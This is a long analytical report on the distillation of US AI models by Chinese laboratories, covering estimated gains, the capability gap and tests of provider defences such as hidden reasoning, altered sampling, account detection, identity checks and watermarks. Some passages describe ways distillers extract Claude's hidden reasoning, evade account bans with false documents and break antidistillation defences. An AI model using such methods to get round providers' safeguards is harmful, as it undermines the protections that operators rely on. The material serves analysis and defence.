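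On the same assumption, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February total between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens. Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. DeepSeek had greatly improved R1's small student models with only slightly more text, about 4.3 billion tokens, but those models had little reasoning ability to begin with, whereas DeepSeek's own leading models already had a lot. Some of the exchanges were also only requests for Claude to grade answers or rewrite political questions.

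Epoch AI tried to convert such gains into computing power, the resource that Chinese companies most lack. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI's evidence came from several rather different comparisons:

- To match the science scores of R1's students by ordinary means, a developer would need several times as much computing power for the first stage of training. Matching their mathematics scores would take hundreds of times as much or more.
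- Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred the full GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

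The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so reducing either saves computing power. Epoch AI warns that the comparisons don't translate exactly into such savings. It tentatively infers that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for a broad set of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

Suppose a company has a tenth of its rival's computing power, and distillation lets it reach a given level of capability with a quarter of the computing power it would otherwise need. It can then compete as if it had four tenths of its rival's computing power, which cuts the rival's advantage from 10 times to 2.5 times. The advantage would be larger if the rival also saved computing power by distilling its own unreleased models, as leading laboratories do. Epoch AI thinks companies with less computing power still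 benefit more, and that they can save much more than several-fold if they want only a few narrow abilities.

### The dispute over the main cause

A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and Reuters reported no measurements from any of them. American officials were seeking tighter restrictions at the time, while people close to the developers have an interest in crediting Chinese engineering.

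Independent researchers have given more detailed reasons for doubting the official's view. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says the main benefit comes early in post-training, when developers fine-tune a model on roughly a million prompts with good answers to start it reasoning. They then have to generate and filter more data and put the model through extensive reinforcement learning. As they do more reinforcement learning, a smaller share of the final performance comes from the teacher model's answers. Lambert expects the teacher to help most when a laboratory enters a field where it has little experience, such as research-level physics.

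Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that cutting Chinese laboratories off from American models wouldn't greatly hamper them. In Millidge's view, distilled answers only give reinforcement learning a starting point, and laboratories can get one in other ways or do without. They can sample many answers from their own model and train on the best, or pay experts to write solutions, as Western laboratories already do through companies such as Scale and Mercor. They can also start reinforcement learning without any examples, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Millidge thinks Chinese developers prefer distillation because it's cheaper and easier.

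Both have some stake in the question, since Zyphra distils other companies' models and Lambert's team used outputs from other models to build Olmo 3. Their technical argument is still strong against the claim that Chinese progress would stop without distillation, but it is weaker against the claim that distillation saved a lot of time. A laboratory that could have hired a thousand mathematicians still saves several months if it gets usable solutions from Claude in a week.

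The argument also depends on how much a teacher model can contribute during reinforcement learning itself, by grading attempts and writing tasks, as Claude allegedly did for several Chinese companies. Lambert answers that models are unreliable graders and that the strongest are too expensive to use at this scale. He also considers the samples Anthropic reported in February too few to have had a substantial effect. The task-writing that Anthropic described in September is harder to dismiss, because a company can reuse a good task and its automatic check for as long as the task remains difficult for the company's model.

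### How far behind Chinese models have been

If distillation were the main cause of Chinese progress, the distance between Chinese and American models might show it. The most useful long-running measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. As scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, it gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. It then finds the values that best predict all the observed scores, using a curve of this kind:

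expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because the index fits all the benchmarks together, it can compare models that were tested on different ones, and it gives less weight to success on easy benchmarks.

By this measure, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Its list of models ends in December 2025. Later estimates differ in what they compare. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own set of benchmarks in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). In May, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reported an average lag of four months since January, but it compared all open-weight models with closed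 ones.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber ability and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This matters for a program guarding one dangerous skill because the gap narrowed even though providers try to keep their models from giving ordinary customers much cyber help.

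The size of the US-China gap hasn't followed the alleged distillation very closely. According to approximate values read off Epoch AI's chart in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the Washington think tank SCSP, the American lead fell from about 26 ECI points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 it had grown back to about 9, although US agencies say that Chinese companies were extracting billions of tokens during that period. This doesn't show that distillation was useless, because American companies were also spending much more on computing power. SCSP is highly critical of the Chinese campaigns but concedes that the convergence of scores can't show what caused it.

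Both sides would also expect a fairly steady lag. A company would trail its rivals whether it was waiting for the release of a teacher model or reading their papers, imitating their products and buying chips a little later.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, far more than any earlier open-weight model. Moonshot claimed that K3 performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*), but admitted to "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (quoted in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*).

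K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish. As scaling01 notes, 24 of the 35 test vision or work as an agent, and none tests cyber ability, biology or long documents. Outside tests gave very uneven results. The general index in the table is from Artificial Analysis, a testing company whose scores appear in *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The coding and mathematics results come from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The cyber results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), except the American ExploitBench score, which comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

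| Test | Kimi K3 | American comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Building web pages (Code Arena rating) | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5) |
| Artificial Analysis index | 57 | 60 (Fable 5) |
| ECI, preliminary | 155.5 | 160 (Fable 5) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | About 39% | Close to 90% (best models) |
| ExploitBench, attacks on Chrome's software | 32% | 76% (leading models) |
| Simulated network attack, average steps out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 (leading models) |

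K3's distance from the frontier therefore depends on the test. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 puts it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, but more than half of that index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems. On the ECI it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that K3 had toppled the "conventional wisdom" of a six- to eight-month lag. His conclusion that China has caught up is reasonable for some commercial programming work, but the mathematics and cyber results don't support it.

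Six days after the announcement, Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Any such distillation is unlikely to have mattered much, because Moonshot had little time to do it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before K3. It suspended the model for everyone on 12 June, when the US government barred access by foreign nationals, and restored it on 1 July, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported. Moonshot could have queried Fable for about 18 days, 3 in June and 15 in July.

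That was long enough to collect a useful amount of text. At Moonshot's average rate in Anthropic's September report, about 250,000 exchanges a day, it would have collected 4.5 million exchanges if all of them had gone to Fable. But Anthropic says the great majority of the Moonshot traffic it sampled went to the older Opus models. Moonshot would also have had only days to filter the answers, train on them and complete any further reinforcement learning. Lambert concludes that Fable probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher. A late round of fine-tuning could still have improved particular skills, but older Claude models are much more plausible teachers for the rest.

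Zvi Mowshowitz also observes, in *On Kimi K3*, that K3's preliminary overall score (ECI) falls exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Earlier distillation may have helped produce that trend, but a large extra contribution from Fable should have put K3 above it. Mowshowitz calls the model "somewhat distilled" and expects it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

The Decoder proposes that distillation may explain K3's weak cyber results. Anthropic's safeguards block requests for advanced attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn general programming but see few examples of hacking. This explanation predicts that K3 should be weak where providers block requests, but K3 is also far behind on hard mathematics, which they have no reason to block. Moonshot may have trained it less on both hacking and mathematics. If The Decoder is right, safeguards protect a dangerous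 skill even when outsiders copy much else, though only partially. K3 still completed the whole simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts.

### Delays after access tightened

In November 2026 Reuters reported that Zhipu and Moonshot had run into difficulties after OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distill. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion weights, that month. One person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work too. Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models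 for distillation* (2026).

This is the best available evidence that distillation matters to leading Chinese laboratories, because the people who reported a slowdown were close to the companies. It also counts against Millidge's expectation that losing access would do little harm, although Moonshot had lost only some of its teacher models and Reuters' sources didn't say how long a delay the safeguards had caused.

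The only estimate of a longer delay concerns chips. On 19 November, a US rule began requiring licences for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. The rule could also delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 into 2027. It took effect only a week before Reuters published its report, so it can't account for much of the delay that had already occurred. But it will make the cause of any further slowdown in the next few months hard to identify, since the chip rule, the safeguards or both could be responsible.

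### Other explanations for Chinese progress

Computing power is the most serious alternative explanation for K3's performance. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German news summary, cites a report that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for K3's development. Quartz (2026) reports that Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand as well as using a covert platform to distill Fable. Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reports that the Commerce Department was formally investigating Chinese companies' access to such chips. If the chip allegations are true, they weaken the case that K3's performance must have come from distillation.

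Moonshot also made its own technical advances. It changed how layers in its network pass information to one another, letting each layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier groups of layers. In the company's experiments, a model with this design matched an ordinary one while using 20% less training compute. One such improvement is small compared with Epoch AI's several-fold estimate for distillation, but four of them, if their effects multiplied, would reduce the compute needed to 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the original amount.

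Talent and published methods help explain how Moonshot and its competitors find such improvements. Chinese laboratories employ many capable researchers, who can read the same papers as everyone else and may not need much detail. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that came close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding program, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. Several laboratories also built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI announcing its first. Epoch AI notes that knowledge also flows from China to America, and that American companies can pay researchers more. Talent and published methods therefore better explain how Chinese companies keep up than how they would overtake American ones.

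It is harder to tell whether a student model learned from an open-weight teacher or a commercial one, because its answers don't reliably show which teacher it used. A laboratory can run an open model on its own computers, see its full reasoning and collect as much text as it likes without an account with any provider. Lambert reports that the leading open projects have struggled to improve their training recipes by switching to the strongest teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better. If the open model had itself learned from an American one, the student could still acquire some of the American model's capabilities even if its developer were blocked from American services.

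Some of the apparent progress may not reflect greater general ability. Lambert says Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks in a way that makes them look closer to the frontier than they are, because good scores bring attention and customers. The lag is measured between public releases, so it also shrinks if an American company finishes a better model but holds it back for safety testing. In July 2026 scaling01 suspected that such a delay accounted for much of K3's apparent success.

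Chinese laboratories are best placed to separate these causes. A company could repeat only the later stages of training, starting from the same base model. It would replace the American model's answers with answers from an open-weight teacher in one version and from its own model in another, and use the same amount of reinforcement learning in each. Comparing the results would show what the American teacher added at that stage. The comparison would not measure any effect on the base model, or on the tasks and graders unless the company replaced those too.

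Providers could partly estimate the benefit of distillation without the laboratories' help. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish how many exchanges each laboratory devoted to each skill, with dates and the models it used. Outsiders could then check whether a laboratory's next model improved most in the skills it had targeted. If its programming score rose by 15 points and that of a similar laboratory that had collected nothing rose by 8, while both gained 5 in mathematics, the extra 7 points in programming would be a rough estimate of the benefit. That estimate would be too high if the first laboratory had also used more of its own computing power on programming, so the comparison also needs figures on computing use, and tests written after both models had finished training.

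## Tests of defences for a widely served model

Providers can make distillation harder without knowing how much it helps a rival. They can hide what a student model learns most from, alter their answers so that the student learns less from them, turn away suspicious customers, or mark their text so that they can later recognise a model trained on it. Researchers tested versions of all four defences in 2026, mostly on small open models, and Anthropic published some results from defending Claude.

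### Hiding the reasoning

To measure how much protection a provider gains by showing customers only summaries of reasoning traces, Anthropic trained one student model on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of them. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks, and the second scored 71.8%, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. How much protection this gap represents depends on the students' scores before training. If they started at 70%, the summaries gave less than a fifth of the improvement that full traces gave. If they started at 50%, the summaries gave about 70% of it.

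*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested a harsher version along with eight other defences. A 14-billion-weight Qwen model answered 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general conversation. Each defence changed the same saved answers before a 7-billion-weight Qwen student trained on them. Removing all the working, which left only the final result for a mathematics problem, cut the student's score on competition problems from 67.8% to 31.4%. It didn't lower the student's programming score, probably because a finished program contains much of the reasoning behind it. Cutting answers off after 512 or 1,024 tokens had little effect on any test.

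The mathematics result is harder to interpret because the student was already a capable chat model. Training on answers without explanations may have taught it to stop working through problems, as it could before. A distiller could prevent this by leaving those answers out of the training data. Missing explanations are harder for honest customers to work around, because many of them want the explanation more than the answer.

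Defences that hide a model's reasoning must also withstand attempts to extract it. Anthropic described a laboratory that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would expose its reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the laboratory used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A filter that stops nearly every technique can therefore still fail badly, because the distiller only needs to find one that works and repeat it.

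Anthropic responded with a feature called preserved thinking. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the parts of a conversation that come before Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic describes as closing off one way of exposing that reasoning. Older Claude models also can't read the reasoning of newer ones. Some honest developers have to change their software as a result, and an Anthropic help page lists programs that shorten long conversations, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through.

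### Altering the answers

A provider can also keep the reasoning visible but choose versions of it that teach less. Allouah and colleagues derived a general rule for doing this. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the unprotected teacher gives answer y to prompt x, and let v(x, y) measure how much a student would gain from training on that answer. The protected teacher then uses the probabilities

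π*(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(−λ · v(x, y))

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The teacher becomes less likely to give an answer the more useful that answer is to a student, and λ sets the strength of this effect. Suppose two answers, with values of 0 and 2, are equally likely before the defence is applied. If λ is 0.5, the protected teacher gives the less useful answer 73% of the time and the more useful one 27%.

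The provider doesn't have the distiller's student, so it can't observe v and has to estimate it using a proxy, a small model that stands in for the student. Antidistillation sampling, the best-known defence of this kind, works one token at a time and favours tokens predicted to make the proxy worse at a chosen task. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) reports that it reduces the student's accuracy by about 40% when it reduces the teacher's by 20%. Few companies could sell a model that had lost that much accuracy.

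Allouah and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, Product-of-Experts. It treats an answer as valuable if the teacher finds it much more likely than the proxy does, so v is ln(π / π_S), where π_S is the proxy's probability. Substituting this into the rule gives

π* ∝ π^(1−λ) · π_S^λ

The customer in effect gets a blend of the strong model and a weak one. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems, the blend took about 1.6 times the teacher's normal running time, compared with 2.9 times for the leading existing defence. The blend also produced better reasoning.

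Both methods looked stronger against a student that trained on every answer equally than against one that gave more weight to useful answers. Against the leading existing defences, the student that favoured useful answers was about 50% more accurate, for example scoring 30% instead of 20%. Some of the altered traces were easy to discount, such as one that began sensibly and then repeated the word "raiding" over and over. Allouah and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on what leaks, since a real distiller could do more than reweight the answers it already has.

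Cruder changes were even less effective in Jiang's tests. When another model paraphrased every answer as freely as possible, the student scored 69.4% in mathematics, slightly more than with no defence. When Jiang replaced 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones, the student's conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but its programming score rose from 91.5% to 93.9%. A provider using this defence on everyone would also give honest customers wrong answers 30% of the time.

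### Linking the answers that different accounts receive

In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid any loss of quality. Their method keeps the model's probabilities unchanged and alters only the random numbers used to pick tokens. A service normally draws new random numbers for every request. Under this method, an account's tenth question on a topic gets the same random numbers as every other account's tenth question on that topic. Customers with one account notice nothing, because their answers are still independent of each other. But a distiller that spreads similar questions over many accounts receives many similar answers.

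In a simplified case, the model takes no prompts and just produces samples. A distiller with K accounts that each make T requests would normally collect K × T independent samples, and the bound on the student's generalisation error would shrink in proportion to 1/√(KT). Under the defence, all the accounts receive the same T samples, so the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times as large as it would be without the defence. The distiller can still lower the bound by making more requests from each account, but that makes the accounts easier to detect.

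Diao and colleagues tested the full method on image generation, mathematics and programming. For the language tests, they trained three student models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on answers from a Qwen model with 397 billion. These students did worse than students trained on ordinary answers.

The loss should be smaller for a distiller whose accounts cover different topics or who needs only one good answer to each question. The "lossless" claim also depends on each honest customer having one account. A company whose employees ask similar questions from separate accounts and compare the answers would see less variety than it does now.

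### Why a defence can pass one test and fail another

Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about a defence means little without a stated query budget, data budget and interface profile for the distiller. The query budget is the total number of requests the distiller can make, and the data budget is the number of different prompts it has. The interface profile covers what the API accepts and returns, including whether customers can see token probabilities or write the beginning of the model's answer.

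Most earlier tests allowed one request per prompt. Suppose a protected teacher solves 70% of the 5,231 problems that Libon and colleagues used. One request per problem would yield about 3,660 correct solutions. With three requests per problem and independent mistakes, the distiller would get at least one correct solution to about 97% of the problems, or roughly 5,090, so the same defence would look weaker.

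Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling and found that even a distiller limited to one request per problem could clean up the answers before training and recover a significant part of the lost accuracy. They conclude that small changes in what a distiller can do are enough to change whether this defence is judged effective. The provider's choices about the interface also matter. Starting with Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic no longer lets customers write the beginning of Claude's answers.

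Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning after distillation can undo much of the protection that distillation defences provide (*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*).

The widest comparison came in October, in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which built a benchmark of six extraction methods and ten defences. The tests used 1,000 queries, a Qwen teacher with 72 billion weights and a student with 7 billion. Antidistillation sampling weakened students trained on questions that the distiller had generated from templates and follow-ups, but had little effect on students trained directly on answers to a fixed set of questions. Rewriting the teacher's reasoning after it was produced weakened students more consistently, but only slightly.

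Those students may have gained too little from the answers for a defence to make much difference. In a related experiment with Llama models, raising the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 didn't reliably make students more accurate, which suggests that they were learning little from the answers. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that protection varies with the extraction method than of how much protection a frontier provider could expect.

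### Detecting distillers and checking who they are

Providers can look for distillation in both the requests and the accounts that send them. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, two detectors that used only the questions recognised those generated from templates but could hardly distinguish the fixed collection from normal traffic. A provider also has account data of the kind Anthropic used to attribute the campaigns it reported.

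Anthropic can trace proxy accounts to one organisation and act against them all at once. It also runs classifiers that look for attempts to extract reasoning. The company reports that it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt, and that the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests.

Even that error rate can affect many honest customers, because they send most of the requests. If one request in a thousand is an extraction attempt and the classifier catches every attempt, then at an error rate of 0.1%, about half the requests it blocks would come from honest customers. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged customers for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

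Providers also have to decide whether to tell customers they are suspected of distillation. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it altered answers to suspected distillers without notice. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that Anthropic disclosed a silent safeguard in the model's technical documentation but not in the launch announcement. Researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations, and Anthropic apologised, according to WinBuzzer (2026). It now sends suspected distillers' requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and tells the customer. This is fairer to customers it wrongly suspects, but makes it easier for distillers to learn what triggers the safeguard.

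Identity checks are meant to stop a banned distiller from opening new accounts. Anthropic can require customers to prove who they are if it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who don't. The checks make honest customers hand over personal documents, but professional resellers can often get around them. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes suppliers who make false documents and agents who recruit people in low-income countries to complete the checks in person.

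Together, Anthropic's defences seem to have worked well against what they target. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is now "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". Anthropic also gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic, which makes the claim more credible. But the estimate leaves out ordinary answers and any extraction Anthropic did not detect.

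A large reduction can also leave enough text to be useful. Alibaba's campaign may have yielded between 15 billion and 800 billion tokens, so a 99% cut would leave between 150 million and 8 billion. The higher figure is nearly twice the size of the data set DeepSeek used for R1's students. For outsiders to know which figure is closer, Anthropic would need to publish the amount that still gets through as well as the percentage it has stopped.

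### Watermarks that identify a student afterwards

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider hides in a model's text using a secret key. Readers don't notice it, and some schemes leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average, so honest customers lose almost nothing. A student trained on enough watermarked text may pick up the pattern, and the provider can look for it in the student's answers. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports that Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026.

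Their test compares a suspect model's answers with text that the teacher generated with the real key and with each of 999 decoy keys. It first removes the similarities that any model trained on the same subject would show. If the suspect was not trained on the watermarked text, the real key should be no more likely than any decoy to match best, so its chance of coming first by luck is 1 in 1,000.

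Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models, with between 135 million and 8.2 billion weights, on mathematical reasoning from a watermarked teacher. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, their test identified 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token, compared with 29% for the best earlier method. When the watermark depended on three preceding tokens, their test identified 45% and the earlier method 1.3%. Many of the students that their test missed had failed to learn the mathematics.

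The result depends heavily on asking about the right subject. The next table shows how often the tests identified student models distilled on one collection of mathematics problems, with the easier watermark and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Subject of the test questions | New test | Earlier test |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection of mathematics problems | 100% | 49% |
| Other competition mathematics | 74% | 49% |
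| Primary-school word problems | 14% | 13% |
| Programming | 5% | 19% |
| General conversation | 1% | 4% |

With the harder watermark, the new test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text carried the mark. The mark remained detectable after reinforcement learning, but further fine-tuning on unmarked text from other subjects could hide it almost completely. In most cases the mark could still be detected in the student's weights, although that check used the distiller's training text. A provider might have much of this text in its records, and many Chinese laboratories publish their weights, so a provider may be able to run this check in practice.

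Other watermarks did worse in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues and often left no reliable signal in the student. Rewriting the marked answers before training weakened one of these watermarks, but when the rewriting was done by translating the answers into French and back, it also cut the student's accuracy from 58% to 49%.

A reliable watermark could settle disputes about which teacher a model learned from, which the evidence in the US agencies' advisory can't do, but it wouldn't stop anyone from training a student. It also wouldn't show how the student's developer got the text, which matters legally because buying transcripts is different from using stolen credentials. A provider would also need someone to act on the evidence.

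### How Zhipu moved to weaker safeguards

Zhipu's failed attempt to distill hacking skills from Claude Fable is the best field evidence that defences can protect a single dangerous ability. The protection came from limiting what Fable would do for any customer, not from hiding its reasoning or altering its style.

But Zhipu then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which it judged to be less well guarded. A provider's older models and its competitors' models can therefore be gaps in its defences. Anthropic is the only source for this account. It benefits Anthropic by making Fable look well protected and a competitor less so, but it also includes an unflattering admission about Opus 4.6.

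Zhipu later released a model that the US standards agency NIST identified as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China. Blocking one teacher model therefore didn't keep the company from reaching a high level of cyber ability, though the release doesn't show how much Zhipu gained from either American model.

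Moonshot's reported move to models from Google and Meta fits the same pattern. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic warns distillers will go to less protected services unless other providers adopt similar defences. A distiller who can choose among several good teachers is limited mainly by the defences of the least protected one.

### Information-sharing, sanctions and the law

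Uren argues that the US government won't be able to close the market through which Chinese users reach American models. Its customers include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI laboratories, and its suppliers can adjust to any restriction short of cutting everyone off. The transcripts that laboratories buy are a by-product of this market, which would exist without those sales.

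This is persuasive about the market as a whole, but a government could make large-scale distillation harder without closing the market. At its peak, Alibaba sent about 850 requests a day from each of its accounts, which should stand out from ordinary use. If providers share what they know about such accounts, a distiller banned by one company will have more trouble moving to the next. Purchased transcripts are harder to stop, as Martindale (2026) also notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. But their buyers can't choose the prompts, so forcing laboratories to rely on purchased transcripts would still provide some protection.

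Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues for this kind of information-sharing, with an antitrust exemption so that competitors can cooperate safely. Sokhansanj thinks intellectual property law fits distillation badly. Copyright doesn't protect text without a human author, distillation doesn't copy a patented method, and it is hard to call an answer a trade secret when anyone with an account can get it.

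Sokhansanj considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, more promising. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, breaking a website's terms of service alone generally does not violate the Act, but using false accounts or other people's credentials to regain access after a ban might. A judgment against a laboratory in China could still be hard to enforce.

The argument about trade secrets may already need revising. Sokhansanj wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers were obtaining full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. In September Anthropic reported that several laboratories had obtained it. If a court accepted the evidence, providers would have a stronger trade-secret claim than they seemed to have in July, and hiding reasoning would have a legal benefit as well as a technical one.

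Sanctions could hurt companies that do business in the United States, such as Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York. Uren thinks direct action against particular companies is more promising than attacking the market, but doubts that Washington will risk damaging its relations with Beijing. In June it held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. Martindale reports that China has since threatened countermeasures against attempts to constrain its AI models. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, well before the campaigns that Anthropic describes, so a listing alone doesn't stop distillation.

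The United States had taken few binding measures against distillation by late 2026. Zhou found in mid-October that the government had put no company on the Entity List for distilling models. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorise sanctions, had passed a House committee in April, but Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to enact it on 15 November. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by ten named Chinese developers, along with models distilled from them. This would reduce demand for distilled models but would not protect the models they were distilled from. In their report of 20 November, the House committees recommended sharing threat information and penalising illicit extraction, but these were still proposals.

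### What defences do to the price

None of these defences has been shown to block leakage from a widely served model, but some can make it much more expensive. Uren says Chinese users were paying 70% to 90% less than the official price for Claude in July. At the full list price and 1,000 tokens per answer, the output from Alibaba's campaign would have cost under $4 million. If Anthropic's defences now make each useful token 10 to 100 times as expensive, the same amount of output would cost roughly $40 million to $400 million. Developers have reportedly spent sums in that range on training a frontier model, and at that price some laboratories might prefer to generate the data themselves.

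The increase applies only to Claude's reasoning, and the calculation assumes that failed attempts cost as much as successful ones. A distiller can instead accept summaries, buy transcripts or use another provider's model. It only has to pay for the cheapest source good enough for its purpose, so one company's defences raise the price only until the distiller finds an alternative.

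## Cases in which a strong model was served to few people or none

A provider can also withhold its strongest model from the public. Distillers then have to use weaker teachers, however well they evade defences. Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted models this way in 2026, mainly to keep hacking abilities away from attackers. Preventing distillation was at most a secondary aim, but these cases come closest to a comparison between a widely served model and a closely held one.

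### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model could also write programs to exploit many of these flaws, almost entirely without human guidance. Anthropic expected other developers to build models with the same ability soon, and wanted defenders to repair important software first.

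Project Glasswing began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also initially included more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defensive work, such as scanning their own code, and share what they learned where they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

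On 2 June Anthropic said it was admitting about 150 more organisations to the group, based in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. By that date the original members had found more than 10,000 severe flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October the company moved members into a larger verification programme, which has three tiers of access and which security professionals can apply to join.

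Most of Mythos Preview's capabilities stayed exclusive for only nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. It also reported that safeguards did not switch the customer to the weaker Opus 4.8 in more than 95% of Fable sessions, and that Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions. From June the restriction therefore mainly covered hacking, biology and chemistry. A distiller who wanted general reasoning or programming could try to get it from Fable.

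### No reported attempts on Mythos

In September Anthropic said it had observed no distillation attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, although Chinese laboratories had heavily targeted its public models. Restricting access should have this effect, because a reseller cannot open thousands of fake accounts with a service that admits about 200 organisations by name, as it can with a public one.

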